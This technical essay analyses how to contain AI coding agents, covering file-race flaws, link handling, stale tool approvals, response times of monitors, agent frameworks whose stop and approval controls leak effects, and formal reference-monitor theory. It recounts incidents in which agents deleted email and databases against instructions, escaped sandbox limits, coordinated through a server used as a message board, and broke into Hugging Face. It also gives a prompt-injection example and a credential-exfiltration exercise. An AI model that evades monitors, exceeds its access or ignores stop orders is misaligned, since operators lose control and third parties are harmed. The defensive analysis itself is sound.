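Wang and Zheng ran ten fixed tests of Sandlock, such as reading a forbidden file or connecting to an unlisted host, and all ten gave the expected result. None involved a race, so the tests don't show that Sandlock is safe against TOCTOU. That claim rests on its design, which seems sound.

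### Working with open files instead of paths

A file descriptor keeps referring to the file that the program opened, even if someone renames that file or puts another in its place. Bishop and Dilger work out which combinations of path and descriptor leave room for the flaw:

| How the check refers to the file | How the later operation refers to it | Can the name come to mean another file in between? |
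|---|---|---|
| By path | By path | Yes |
| By path | By a descriptor from a separate lookup | Yes |
| By descriptor | By path | Yes |
| By the path in the call that opens the file | By the descriptor that call returned | No |
| By descriptor | By the same descriptor | No |

The practical rule is to open the file first, check it through the descriptor, and then read or write through that same descriptor. Fanotify's permission events partly follow this pattern because the listener gets a descriptor for the file the program is opening and doesn't need to look up the path again.

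A seccomp supervisor can do the same for a target. It opens the file itself, checks it, and installs the open descriptor directly in the target, using an operation added in Linux 5.9. According to the Linux manual pages, Linux 5.14 added a way to install the descriptor and return it as the result of the target's call in one step. The target gets the file that the supervisor checked, and the path in the target's memory no longer matters.

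Folders have descriptors too. When a program calls `open`, a folder in the path can change while the kernel is still working through it. The Linux manual pages' *openat(2)* gives this as one of the reasons for adding `openat` alongside the older call. With `openat`, a program that holds a descriptor for the right folder can start from there, so changes to the folders above it have no effect, though folders below it can still change.

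A descriptor fixes which file the program uses, but not what is in it. If the agent edits a script after a reviewer approves it and then runs it, the descriptor still refers to the same file, but the content is no longer what the reviewer approved. Bishop and Dilger accordingly treat reading more strictly than writing. When a program is about to overwrite a file, the old content doesn't matter, but when it is about to read one, untrusted users must not be able to change the file itself. The reviewer could copy the agent's script to a place where the agent can't write, then approve and run the copy. Locking the file also works if the lock stops every writer and takes effect before the check.

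### Resolving links before validating a path

Symbolic links are likely to cause trouble for agents because operators often limit an agent's access to a folder. Anthropic ran into this with Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, where it mounts a folder the user has chosen. A link in that folder can point outside it. If the software checks the path before following the link, it approves a path that appears to be inside the folder and then opens a file elsewhere. Anthropic advises resolving symbolic links before validating the path.

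This mistake doesn't require a race, since the link may have been there all along. MITRE notes that not every problem with symbolic links is a TOCTOU problem. But resolving the link first doesn't rule out a race. One of MITRE's examples of faulty code resolves a link, checks who owns the file, and then reads the file by name. Somebody can replace the file with a new link after the code resolves the first link and before it reads the file. Anthropic's ordering is necessary, but the program also has to use the same file it found when it resolved the path.

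Linux can do all of this in a single call, `openat2`, which was added in Linux 5.6. As the Linux manual page *openat2(2)* explains, a program gives the kernel a descriptor for a folder, a path, and rules for resolving the path. Under the rule `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the call fails if any step of the path leads outside the folder. `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` blocks symbolic links, and `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` blocks crossing into another mount. The kernel enforces the rules as it follows the path and returns a descriptor for the file it reached, so the program has no separate path check that could be out of date by the time it opens the file.

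If another process moves folders during the call, the kernel sometimes can't be sure that a `..` step, which goes up one level, stayed inside the folder. The call then fails, and the program can try again. This check is evidently hard to get right. FreeBSD's earlier version of the "beneath" rule had a bug that made it insecure, and FreeBSD later replaced it with one modelled on Linux's.

Refusing all links would be simpler, but links are common, and the manual recommends making that rule optional unless a program needs it for a specific security purpose. For a project folder, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` is probably the better default because it allows relative links that stay inside the folder.

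The `openat2` rules apply only to the call that uses them. They suit a trusted program that opens files at an agent's request, such as a file-editing tool or a supervisor. They don't restrict a shell command that the agent runs itself, because that command can open the file with an ordinary call without them. A seccomp filter can't require the rules either, because a program passes them by pointer and the filter can't follow pointers.

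To cover those commands as well, the kernel has to make the check when it uses the file. By then it has its own copy of the path and has followed every link, so it can apply the rule to the file it is about to open without relying on the agent's memory. An operator can get some of this protection without special software by running the agent's tools under an account that has no access to the forbidden files. Similarly, MITRE recommends that privileged programs take on the current user's identity before accessing that user's files. The kernel then applies the user's own permissions whenever it opens a file.

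### Approvals that go stale

The same pattern can occur over days instead of microseconds. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and identifies four root causes behind the problems they address. One is that "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". Rashidi puts both file races and tools that change after a user has approved them in this group, and notes that the two lines of research don't cite each other.

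A user's approval of a tool on an MCP server can go out of date. The user reads the tool's description, decides that it is harmless and approves it, and the agent then uses it for weeks under that approval. According to Anthropic, if the tool runs on the user's own machine, the user can read its code and pin the version, so that the agent keeps using the version they approved. A remote tool runs on somebody else's server, and its owner can change it at any time, so the agent may end up using a tool that does something the user never approved.

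Checking a tool's description again before each call would catch a changed description, but not a server that changed its behaviour and kept the description the same. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory. It advises users to treat all others as untrusted and to try them first on fake data, in an environment where they can do little damage. Such a trial is worth doing, but it shows only how the tool behaved at the time. Limiting which data and credentials the tool receives still protects users if its behaviour changes later.

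An agent can similarly keep a permission after it no longer needs it, such as access to a database that it used for only one part of a task. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that issues a temporary permission for each subtask and withdraws it when the subtask ends.

An agent can also create the interval itself by checking something in one tool call and acting on it in a later one. It might read a file, spend several seconds generating its next step, and then write an update based on the old content. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested repairs for such sequences, including prompt changes, a monitor that halts risky pairs of calls, and a method that fuses the check and the use into one tool. Rashidi reports that the combination reduced the share of runs with a TOCTOU flaw only from 12% to 8% on a set of 66 tasks. Fusing two calls removes the seconds the model spends between them, but a small gap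 remains if the fused tool still looks up the file by name twice. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap in agents that use a web browser, where the page can change between the agent's choice of a target and its click.

Rashidi also counts a flaw in Claude Code as a race of this kind. Before version 1.0.111, the program could run code from an untrusted project before the user had said whether to trust it. This seems to be a different mistake, since the code ran before the user had approved anything, not after an approval had gone stale. Anthropic fixed it by making the program wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything from the project's own settings. That fix would not help with a tool that changes after approval.

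## How long it takes to turn an alert into a stop

A reactive watcher can report an action accurately and still fail to contain the agent, because a program or a person has to act on the report. The response has three stages. *Observing* lasts from the action until the watcher has read the event. *Deciding* lasts until a program or a person has decided whether to stop the agent. *Stopping* lasts until the agent's last effect has ended, which may be well after the order to stop.

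Let O, D and S be these three times. Let T be the time from the first action the watcher can report to the moment the effect becomes irreversible. The response succeeds only if

O + D + S < T

The response has to be fast enough whenever the agent must be stopped, which may be while a large build is filling the event queue, so a fast average response time is not enough.

### One fast act and one slow leak

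The numbers in the next two examples are illustrative. Suppose an agent's script opens a file of credentials and sends the contents to an outside host 40 ms later. The watcher reads the event after 5 ms, a classifier takes 800 ms to judge it, and killing the script takes another 5 ms. The whole response takes 810 ms, so the script is killed 770 ms after it sends the credentials. A faster watcher would hardly help, because the response would still be 760 ms late even if reading the event and killing the script took no time.

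A fixed rule that kills any process opening that file would skip the judgement and respond in 10 ms, with 30 ms to spare. But an operator willing to stop the agent every time, regardless of the circumstances, could simply deny it access to the file.

Now suppose the agent copies files to an outside host at 20 a second, and the operator's response is the same. About 16 files leave in 810 ms. If the folder holds 10,000 files, the watcher has saved nearly all of them. For harm that builds up at a steady rate r,

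loss ≈ r × (O + D + S)

Responding to alerts can therefore cap slow, accumulating harm, but it can't prevent a single fast, irreversible act, and each of the 16 copies is one. The cap is also on the number of files copied, not their value, so it helps little if the agent copied a private key first.

The real loss would probably be higher than 16 files. Copying one file is normal work for a coding agent, so the watcher has to wait for a pattern. If it alerts only after 100 copies, the agent will have copied about 116 files by the time it is stopped. Ten agents copying at the same rate would take about 160 files during the 810 ms response alone.

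Deciding is usually the longest part, and 800 ms is optimistic if the judge is a language model. Li and colleagues fed broken or missing model replies to the permission monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both monitors blocked the action every time, but only after one to three minutes of retries. The delay did no harm because these monitors check actions before they run. If a reactive monitor took that long, an agent copying 20 files a second would copy 1,200 to 3,600 files in that time.

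An operator can also try to make T longer. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, describes an agent that misinterpreted a routine task at a company serving rental businesses and caused a 30-hour outage. Nobody could have read an alert, understood it and intervened in the nine seconds the deletion took.

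PocketOS later recovered its data with help from its cloud provider, Railway. Tom's Hardware reports that deletions made through Railway's API had taken effect immediately, with no way to undo them, while those made on its web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway now allows 48 hours for both. A mistaken deletion could still cause an outage, but the customer has two days to notice it before the data is gone.

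### Why a stop order may not end the work

On Linux, killing a process such as the agent's shell doesn't automatically kill the child processes it started. The kernel assigns them a new parent, and they keep running.

Li and colleagues tested how coding agents stop background tasks. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI ended the task properly by sending the equivalent of Ctrl-C to its terminal. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them, and the number it gave for each one identified the shell around the process, not the process itself. Each program behaved the same way in all five of its runs. That is enough to show that Claude Code's success message is unreliable, though not that its stop tool always fails. The researchers told the vendors, so later versions may behave differently.

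A false report of success is worse than an error message, because the operator has no reason to keep looking. An operator could measure S by running a harmless task that writes the time to a file every few milliseconds, ordering a stop, and checking the last entry.

Sending the agent a message is an even weaker way to stop it, because it works only if the agent complies. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of messages despite her repeated attempts to stop it remotely. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* recounts that she had to run to the computer, and the deletions ended only when she killed all the processes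 on it.

Shutting down the whole container or virtual machine ends every process inside it, including orphaned children, but not work the agent has handed to something outside, such as a build server or another agent. Scheduled tasks can also remain after a session ends. Li and colleagues found that a task scheduled in Claude Code was still on the schedule when they resumed the session, although it didn't run in their test.

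Stopping an agent also does not cancel the requests it has already sent. If an agent asks a cloud service to delete a database and the operator kills the agent a moment later, the service will normally still delete the database, because it has received a complete and valid request. To stop the deletion, the operator would need a way to cancel it at the service.

### What agent frameworks do when an operator says stop

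Many developers build agents with frameworks, libraries that run the model's tool calls and offer ready-made controls. An approval gate pauses the agent until a person accepts or rejects an action, cancellation ends a run early, and a timeout ends it after a set period. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these controls in six open-source frameworks against what an operator would reasonably expect of them:

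- While the run waits for approval, none of the effects that the gate is meant to hold back takes place.
- An action that the person rejects never happens.
- When the run resumes, it doesn't repeat an effect.
- Once the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout, no further effect lands.

Khan derives this from the names of the controls, the documentation and a bug report filed by one framework's maintainer. The frameworks' makers don't promise all of it as a formal specification.

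The tests used small workflows with no language model, so the results depend only on the framework. Each simulated effect wrote a log entry when it happened, so Khan could compare its time with that of the pause or stop.

| Framework | Can an effect run during an approval pause? | Can an effect land after cancellation? | Can an effect land after the time limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
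| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | It has no gate before the action | Yes | Yes, and the caller gets the error only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The effects that occur after cancellation mostly come from tools that run in a separate thread. The framework can stop waiting for such a tool but can't interrupt it, so the tool finishes its work after the operator has been told that the run is over. Tools written to hand control back regularly stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids part of the problem by not allowing timeouts on tools it can't interrupt.

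Repeated effects were less common. Both versions of LangGraph restart the interrupted step from its beginning when the run resumes, so if the step sent an email just before the approval request, it sends the email again. Three other frameworks keep a record of completed work and don't repeat it.

The approval gate has the most serious flaw. A model can request several tool calls in one turn, and the framework may run them in parallel. If one call waits for approval and another sends an email, the gate pauses only its own call. The email goes out while the person is still reading the request, so rejecting the plan can't stop it. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 effects that ran parallel to the gate in the same step happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for a later step did, nor did any of the 363 effects that came after the gate on its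 own path.

Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that were likely to produce such parallel calls. The effect happened during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs with an effect during the pause, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

DeepSeek never requested the calls together, but whenever another model did, the effect ran. In the same 1,200 runs with every effect routed through a separate gate outside the framework, no effects ran during the pause.

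A faster answer from the person would have made no difference. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the effect happened during it in all 20 runs at every length. LangGraph completes the parallel calls before it returns control to the program that could deliver the person's answer. In one demonstration with a real web request, the request arrived 512 ms before the rejection, which was the delay Khan had scripted.

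The figure of 215 in 1,200 is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use, because Khan chose the tasks to trigger it and the models are no longer current. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that other researchers wrote, the two models tested usually took one consequential action at a time. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that need two consequential actions, such as deploying software and announcing it, the model requested both in one turn in all 500 runs. Khan also collected 13 public bug reports about related failures. None describes an action that ran while its user was deciding, so the evidence for that failure comes from the experiments. An affected user might never find out, or might blame the tool.

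### How OpenAI's staff responded in 2026

When agents at OpenAI went outside their limits in 2026, people took far longer to respond than any of these programs. OpenAI was training and testing new models, and it intended most of the agents to work separately and without open internet access. Instead, agents used an internal server for software packages as a message board, reached the internet and, in July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the agents involved in the break-in were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws.

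On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out that investigation. They studied the agents but did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies, so the record of what staff noticed and did comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

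| Date in 2026 | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The published accounts mention no stop |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
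| July 4–5 | Heavy agent traffic made the server unavailable, and responders found signs of unauthorised administrator access | Opened a security incident, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 6–7 | No new alert reported | Put a rebuilt server into service and resumed the evaluations |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
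| July 19 | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC |
| July 20–21 | Responders found evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the intrusion | Informed Hugging Face, blocked the evaluation and disclosed the incident publicly |
| July 23–29 | Staff found another version of the main model still running | Had reported the whole model family shut down by July 23, then shut down the remaining version on July 29 |

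About 40 days passed between the first observation in May and the action on July 5. The June alert came within a day or so of the agents gaining administrator access, and the responders correctly identified the message board but decided to let the run continue. OpenAI acted eight days later because the server had gone down. A faster monitor would not have made it act sooner, since O was short and the delay was all in D.

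OpenAI says the message board and its significance were "not apparent" to the leaders handling the July 5 incident, although one internal team had observed the board in May and responders had traced it in June. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer outside OpenAI, writes that the team in May "did nothing about it" and calls the July repair a band-aid. OpenAI doesn't say what that team did, so "did nothing" goes a little beyond the published record. OpenAI does concede that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

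The July 5 response cut off the agents' access and, as a side effect, wiped the message board, but it didn't change what the agents were trying to do. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the end of July 8 agents were back on the internet with a new message board. METR found that 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

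During the attack, agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of linked machines). OpenAI's timeline records no action against them in those days. The activity fell off after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine. The alert that started OpenAI's response came a week later.

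On July 19, responders stopped the first runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, according to OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets (at 14:43), took control of a machine in an OpenAI research cluster (at 15:59) and created an administrator account (at 16:48). Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping the runs. Ending a run also doesn't remove the material it left on the server, and some of the agents active that day had picked up material left there by agents in earlier runs.

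Under limits OpenAI has since set, its monitoring of models' written reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the teams it pages can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. With these limits, the July 19 alert would have led to a pause at about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets.

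OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI has the benefit of hindsight, and the June alert also reached staff in good time. The more important change is probably that staff should now pause a run unless they can show that the alarm is false. In June, the run continued unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI is also working on tools that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

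A one-hour response would have been fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that lasted for days, but the agent that copies 20 files a second can copy 72,000 in that time.

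## What a reference monitor requires and what it can enforce

A check that every action must pass before it takes effect doesn't have to be faster than the agent. Computer scientists worked out in the 1970s what such a check requires, and later research established which rules it can enforce.

### The 1972 requirements

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of a panel that studied the problem. Most computer security at the time kept outsiders away from the machine. The panel was more concerned about a "malicious user", who has a legitimate account and can write and run any program. A coding agent is in much the same position, because it has an account and a shell, and an instruction planted in a web page can turn it against its operator.

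The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a user or program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- It is always invoked, so that no access avoids the check.
- It is tamperproof.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Without a complete analysis, nobody can know whether the monitor meets the other two requirements. According to Anderson, any programs that run without the check become part of the security mechanism, so they must also be tamperproof and small enough to analyse.

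Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. A hardware register acted as a simple reference monitor by keeping each user's program inside its own part of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the register's check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. One could instead treat the whole operating system as the monitor, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse, and people testing its security had broken into it more than once.

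The panel accepted a simpler arrangement in one case. A database query program could check its own users' requests on an ordinary computer, as long as trusted people had built the system and the users could not write programs on it. A coding agent with a shell can write programs, so the checks that Li and colleagues found inside individual tools don't contain it.

### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* turned the requirement that the check is always invoked into a general design principle called *complete mediation*. The system must check every access to every object, including during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. For a coding agent, that includes when the agent program opens a project and when a crashed listener restarts. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify who made each request. Inotify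 can't provide this because its events don't identify the process.

Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of remembering the result of an earlier check to save time, because the permission may have changed since. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents by requiring a check on each access attempt, not just the first. In its design, a short-lived agent does the task and has to request any personal data through a filter. A separate firewall examines everything that passes between this agent and the outside world. The filter may always be invoked, but its rules are prompts that the system keeps refining automatically, so nobody could analyse it completely. The firewall is a better candidate for a reference monitor because its rules are fixed.

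Another principle from 1975 is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks a legitimate user, who complains, while an omission from a list of prohibitions allows a forbidden access that may go unnoticed. A watcher that looks for known signs of trouble works from a list of prohibitions.

### How a reactive watcher measures up

A reactive watcher doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked, because it is invoked only after an action. Even then, it may miss some actions, because event queues can overflow and some file changes produce no event.

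The monitor can be tamperproof if the operator runs it on another machine, or under an account the agent can't control, and keeps its log there too.

An after-the-fact monitor can also be small. A few hundred lines of code can read events and issue a stop order, and a careful reviewer could check all of them. The review could establish that the program responds correctly to each event it receives, but not that forbidden effects never happen, because that depends on whether the response is faster than the agent. If a language model judges the events, nobody can test it on every case.

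Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of break-ins could replace prevention, an idea they call *compromise recording*. It works for a tactical plan, since a commander who knows the enemy has seen the plan can make a new one. It also works for a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, because a thief has to visibly damage the cabinet to get in. But they noted that computer systems rarely relied on this approach, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage and alter the records. Keeping the log out of the agent's reach stops the agent from altering it, but doesn't help if the agent steals something that can't be replaced, such as customers' medical histories.

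The 1972 panel wanted surveillance as well as a reference monitor. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) says surveillance should detect actual and attempted break-ins and assess the damage.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

A reference monitor that meets all three requirements still can't enforce every rule. Schneider worked out the limits in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) for monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. These monitors include reference monitors, firewalls and most of the protection in operating systems.

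Such a monitor can use only the steps of the current run so far, which puts three limits on the rules it can enforce. Whether a run breaks the rule has to depend on that run alone, because the monitor can't compare it with other possible runs. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later step might have corrected the violation, because the program could end before that step. Any run that breaks the rule must also do so after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have a reason to stop it.

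Rules that meet these conditions are *safety properties*. Let P be the set of runs that obey a rule, σ a run, and σ[..i] the first i steps of σ. P is a safety property if

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ

Every violation therefore has a finite beginning that no later step can repair. Schneider proves that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties.

Access control is a safety property, because a run breaks the rule at the moment someone attempts a forbidden operation. A rule that an agent must eventually release a shared database is not a safety property, because the agent could always release it at the next step, however long it has held it. Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, since the agent breaks it at a definite moment and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

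Rules about information flow are also outside the class, because a single run can't show whether they were broken. Suppose an agent may use a private key but must not reveal anything about it. Checking whether its output depends on the key requires comparing runs with different keys. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as forbidding the agent to send anything once it has read the key, but this also blocks harmless messages. A monitor that refuses every action would enforce every safety property, but the agent couldn't do any work.

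Monitors of this kind combine easily. If one restricts files and another restricts the network, a program under both has to obey both rules, so an operator can split a long policy into parts and use a separate monitor for each.

### "No send after reading a file" as a two-state machine

Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Taken literally, the rule would stop a coding agent almost immediately, because the agent reads project files and sends each result to its model. A usable version limits "read" to the file of cloud credentials and "send" to hosts outside an approved list.

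The monitor for this rule has two states, *not read* and *read*, and starts in *not read*. In that state it accepts every step, and reading the credentials moves it to *read*. In *read* it accepts every step except a send. It has no transition for a send from that state, so it rejects the run if one occurs.

In Anthropic's exercise, the agent read the cloud credentials, encoded them and sent them to an outside address. Suppose it does all this in one script:

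| Step | State before the step | Blocking monitor | Watcher of files and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a project file | Not read | Allows it | Receives a report afterwards |
| 2. Read the credentials | Not read | Allows it and moves to *read* | Receives a report afterwards, but the script has not yet broken the rule |
| 3. Encode the contents in memory | Read | Allows it | Receives nothing |
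| 4. Send them to the outside host | Read | **Halts the script before the send** | **Receives its first report of a violation, after the data has left** |

The watcher can run the same two-state machine and reach the same verdict on every run, but it reaches its verdict on step 4 only after the step has happened. If it killed the script when step 2 was reported, it would be enforcing a stricter rule, that the agent may not read the credentials at all, and it would still be too late, because the agent would already have read them.

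The monitor's state has to cover everything that could carry the data. If the monitor kept a separate state for each process, one process could read the credentials and pass them to another, whose state would still be *not read*. In Schneider's theory, the monitored program can be anything from a single process to a whole system. For a coding agent, it makes sense to monitor the container or virtual machine that holds everything the agent starts.

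### Actions a monitor can observe but not prevent

Schneider pointed out that a monitor that can only halt the system can't enforce every safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains why by distinguishing *controllable* actions, which the monitor can prevent by halting the system first, from *only-observable* actions, such as the passing of time, which it can't prevent.

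A monitor can enforce some rules with time limits but not others. For example, one rule might forbid a login for three time units after a failure. A monitor can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can enforce the rule by refusing the login. Another rule might require the system to answer every request within three time units. That is also a safety property, but a monitor that works by halting the system can't enforce it, because halting the system doesn't stop the clock or produce an answer.

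A purely reactive monitor is the extreme case, because it can observe actions but cannot prevent any of them. Under Basin and colleagues' definition, a monitor must accept any action it can only observe if that action follows an acceptable run. A purely reactive monitor must therefore accept every run, so it can enforce only rules that no run could break. It can still detect violations of many other rules.

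In practice a watcher can do a little more, because it can kill a process to prevent later actions. An action counts as controllable only if the kill always takes effect before it, so O + D + S < T must hold on every run.

An operator might also combine a watcher with a blocking check, so that a firewall closes the network when the watcher reports that the credentials file has been read. This resembles the enforceable login rule, but Basin and colleagues assume that the monitor gets each action before the system carries it out. An inotify report comes after the read, so the script could send its data before the firewall closes the network. With a fanotify permission event, the listener could close the network before letting the script open the file.

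### Monitors that hold actions back or add their own

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied a stronger kind of monitor, the *edit automaton*. Besides halting a program, it can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on the program's behalf, so it can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

Suppose every deployment of new software must have an entry in a change log, and an agent deploys first and writes the entry afterwards. The run breaks the rule if it ends between those two steps, but complies once the agent writes the entry. A halting monitor can't wait to find out whether the agent will write the entry, so it has to refuse the deployment even when the agent would have complied.

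An edit automaton suppresses the deployment and lets the agent continue. When the agent writes the entry, the automaton inserts the held deployment and releases both. If the agent never writes the entry, the deployment never happens. Every sequence of effects the automaton releases obeys the rule, and an agent that does both steps still gets its deployment, but later.

The added power comes from the monitor's ability to delay actions. If it had to release each acceptable action immediately, it would have the same options at the deployment as a halting monitor. Schneider remarked that replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one is "not materially different" from halting. That seems right for an immediate replacement, but not for a monitor that can hold a step and release it once the rest of the run has made it acceptable. Hempel and colleagues' KAIROS monitor holds requests in this way.

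A watcher that restores an overwritten file from a backup also inserts an action. Restoring the file can satisfy a rule that allows the file to be wrong briefly, but not a rule against disclosure.

### Proofs that hold for any agent

These results concern only a program's actions, so they apply to a language model just as they do to a payroll system. Several papers from 2026 use this to prove guarantees about agents without assuming anything about the model.

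David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, consider agents that test websites for security flaws. Such an agent has to be able to attack, but only the client's own systems. The operator writes a contract, and for each action the agent proposes, a monitor checks five things:

- The target is in scope.
- The contract allows this kind of action.
- The contract does not separately forbid it.
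- The action keeps within the budget, counting everything done so far.
- Any data the action is declared to disclose goes to an approved recipient.

In their example, the agent may make up to 10,000 read-only web requests to the client's domain and may report only to the operator's dashboard. A page on the client's site contains a hidden instruction to send all findings to an outside address. If the agent tries to follow it, the monitor blocks the request because the address is out of scope. The monitor can do this without detecting the hidden instruction or determining why the agent made the request.

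The central theorem is that, for any finite sequence of proposed actions, the actions the monitor allows obey the contract. The proof is by induction. Before the agent has acted, nothing has broken the contract. Now suppose the actions allowed so far obey it, and the agent proposes another. If the monitor refuses, nothing changes. If the monitor allows the action, it has just checked that the action obeys the contract given everything before it, so the longer sequence obeys the contract too. David and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it holds equally for a careful model, a hijacked one and one deliberately trying to break the contract.

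*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to submit a proof with each tool call that the call keeps to the contract whatever reply comes back. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and makes the call only if the proof is valid. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent has a budget of 2,000 euros, may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses the call. The agent then has the hotel rated, but it scores 5, so the contract still forbids the booking.

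Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one is comparatively simple, so the trusted program can stay small while the contract's rules become more elaborate. But the guarantee depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool can do. Somebody can write one for a booking tool, but an accurate description of a coding agent's shell would have to allow for almost any effect on anything the shell can reach, which would leave little that the agent could prove. The method therefore seems better suited to agents with a few narrow tools, or to the narrow points where a coding agent's work leaves its sandbox. Some of the contract's terms also rest on judgement. The hotel ratings come from a language model that both parties chose beforehand, and the proof shows only that the agent respected the rating, not that the rating was fair.

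A monitor can enforce its rules perfectly and still have the wrong rules. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows how easily this happens when permissions are used up. Suppose an agent has to delete objects A and B once each. Its list has one permission to delete B, followed by one to delete A, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either object. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time, which nobody wanted.

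Their system checks such changes before they go live. On 51 test changes they wrote, it approved all 21 that kept every existing sequence of calls working and none of the 30 that broke one. The check does not test whether the new rules are safe. For example, raising an agent's limit on sending a report kept every existing sequence working but allowed the agent to send the report twice.

### Why complete mediation is a fact about the deployment

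All three guarantees depend on effects reaching the monitor. David and colleagues call this the Effect Observability Assumption. In their model, every effect corresponds to an event that describes it correctly, each event reaches the monitor before the effect happens, and an effect the monitor refuses can't happen. They call these conditions "deployment obligations, not mechanized lemmas", meaning that Lean has not checked them and the operator has to make them true.

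The theorem proves that a mathematical function, given a list of proposed actions, returns those that obey the contract. Whether a particular laptop sends every action through a program that computes this function depends on conditions outside the theorem, which can change at any time. These include which folders the operator has mounted, which network routes are open, which tool servers the user has connected and whether the kernel has a bug.

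One could try to prove complete mediation as well, by writing a mathematical model of the machine and showing that the model has no path around the monitor. This is worth doing because it can expose paths that nobody had thought of, but someone still has to establish that the real machine matches the model, which at some point takes inspection and testing. Tests alone can't settle the matter because, as Anderson observed, a team of test attackers can prove that a flaw exists, but if the team fails, the system's security remains unknown.

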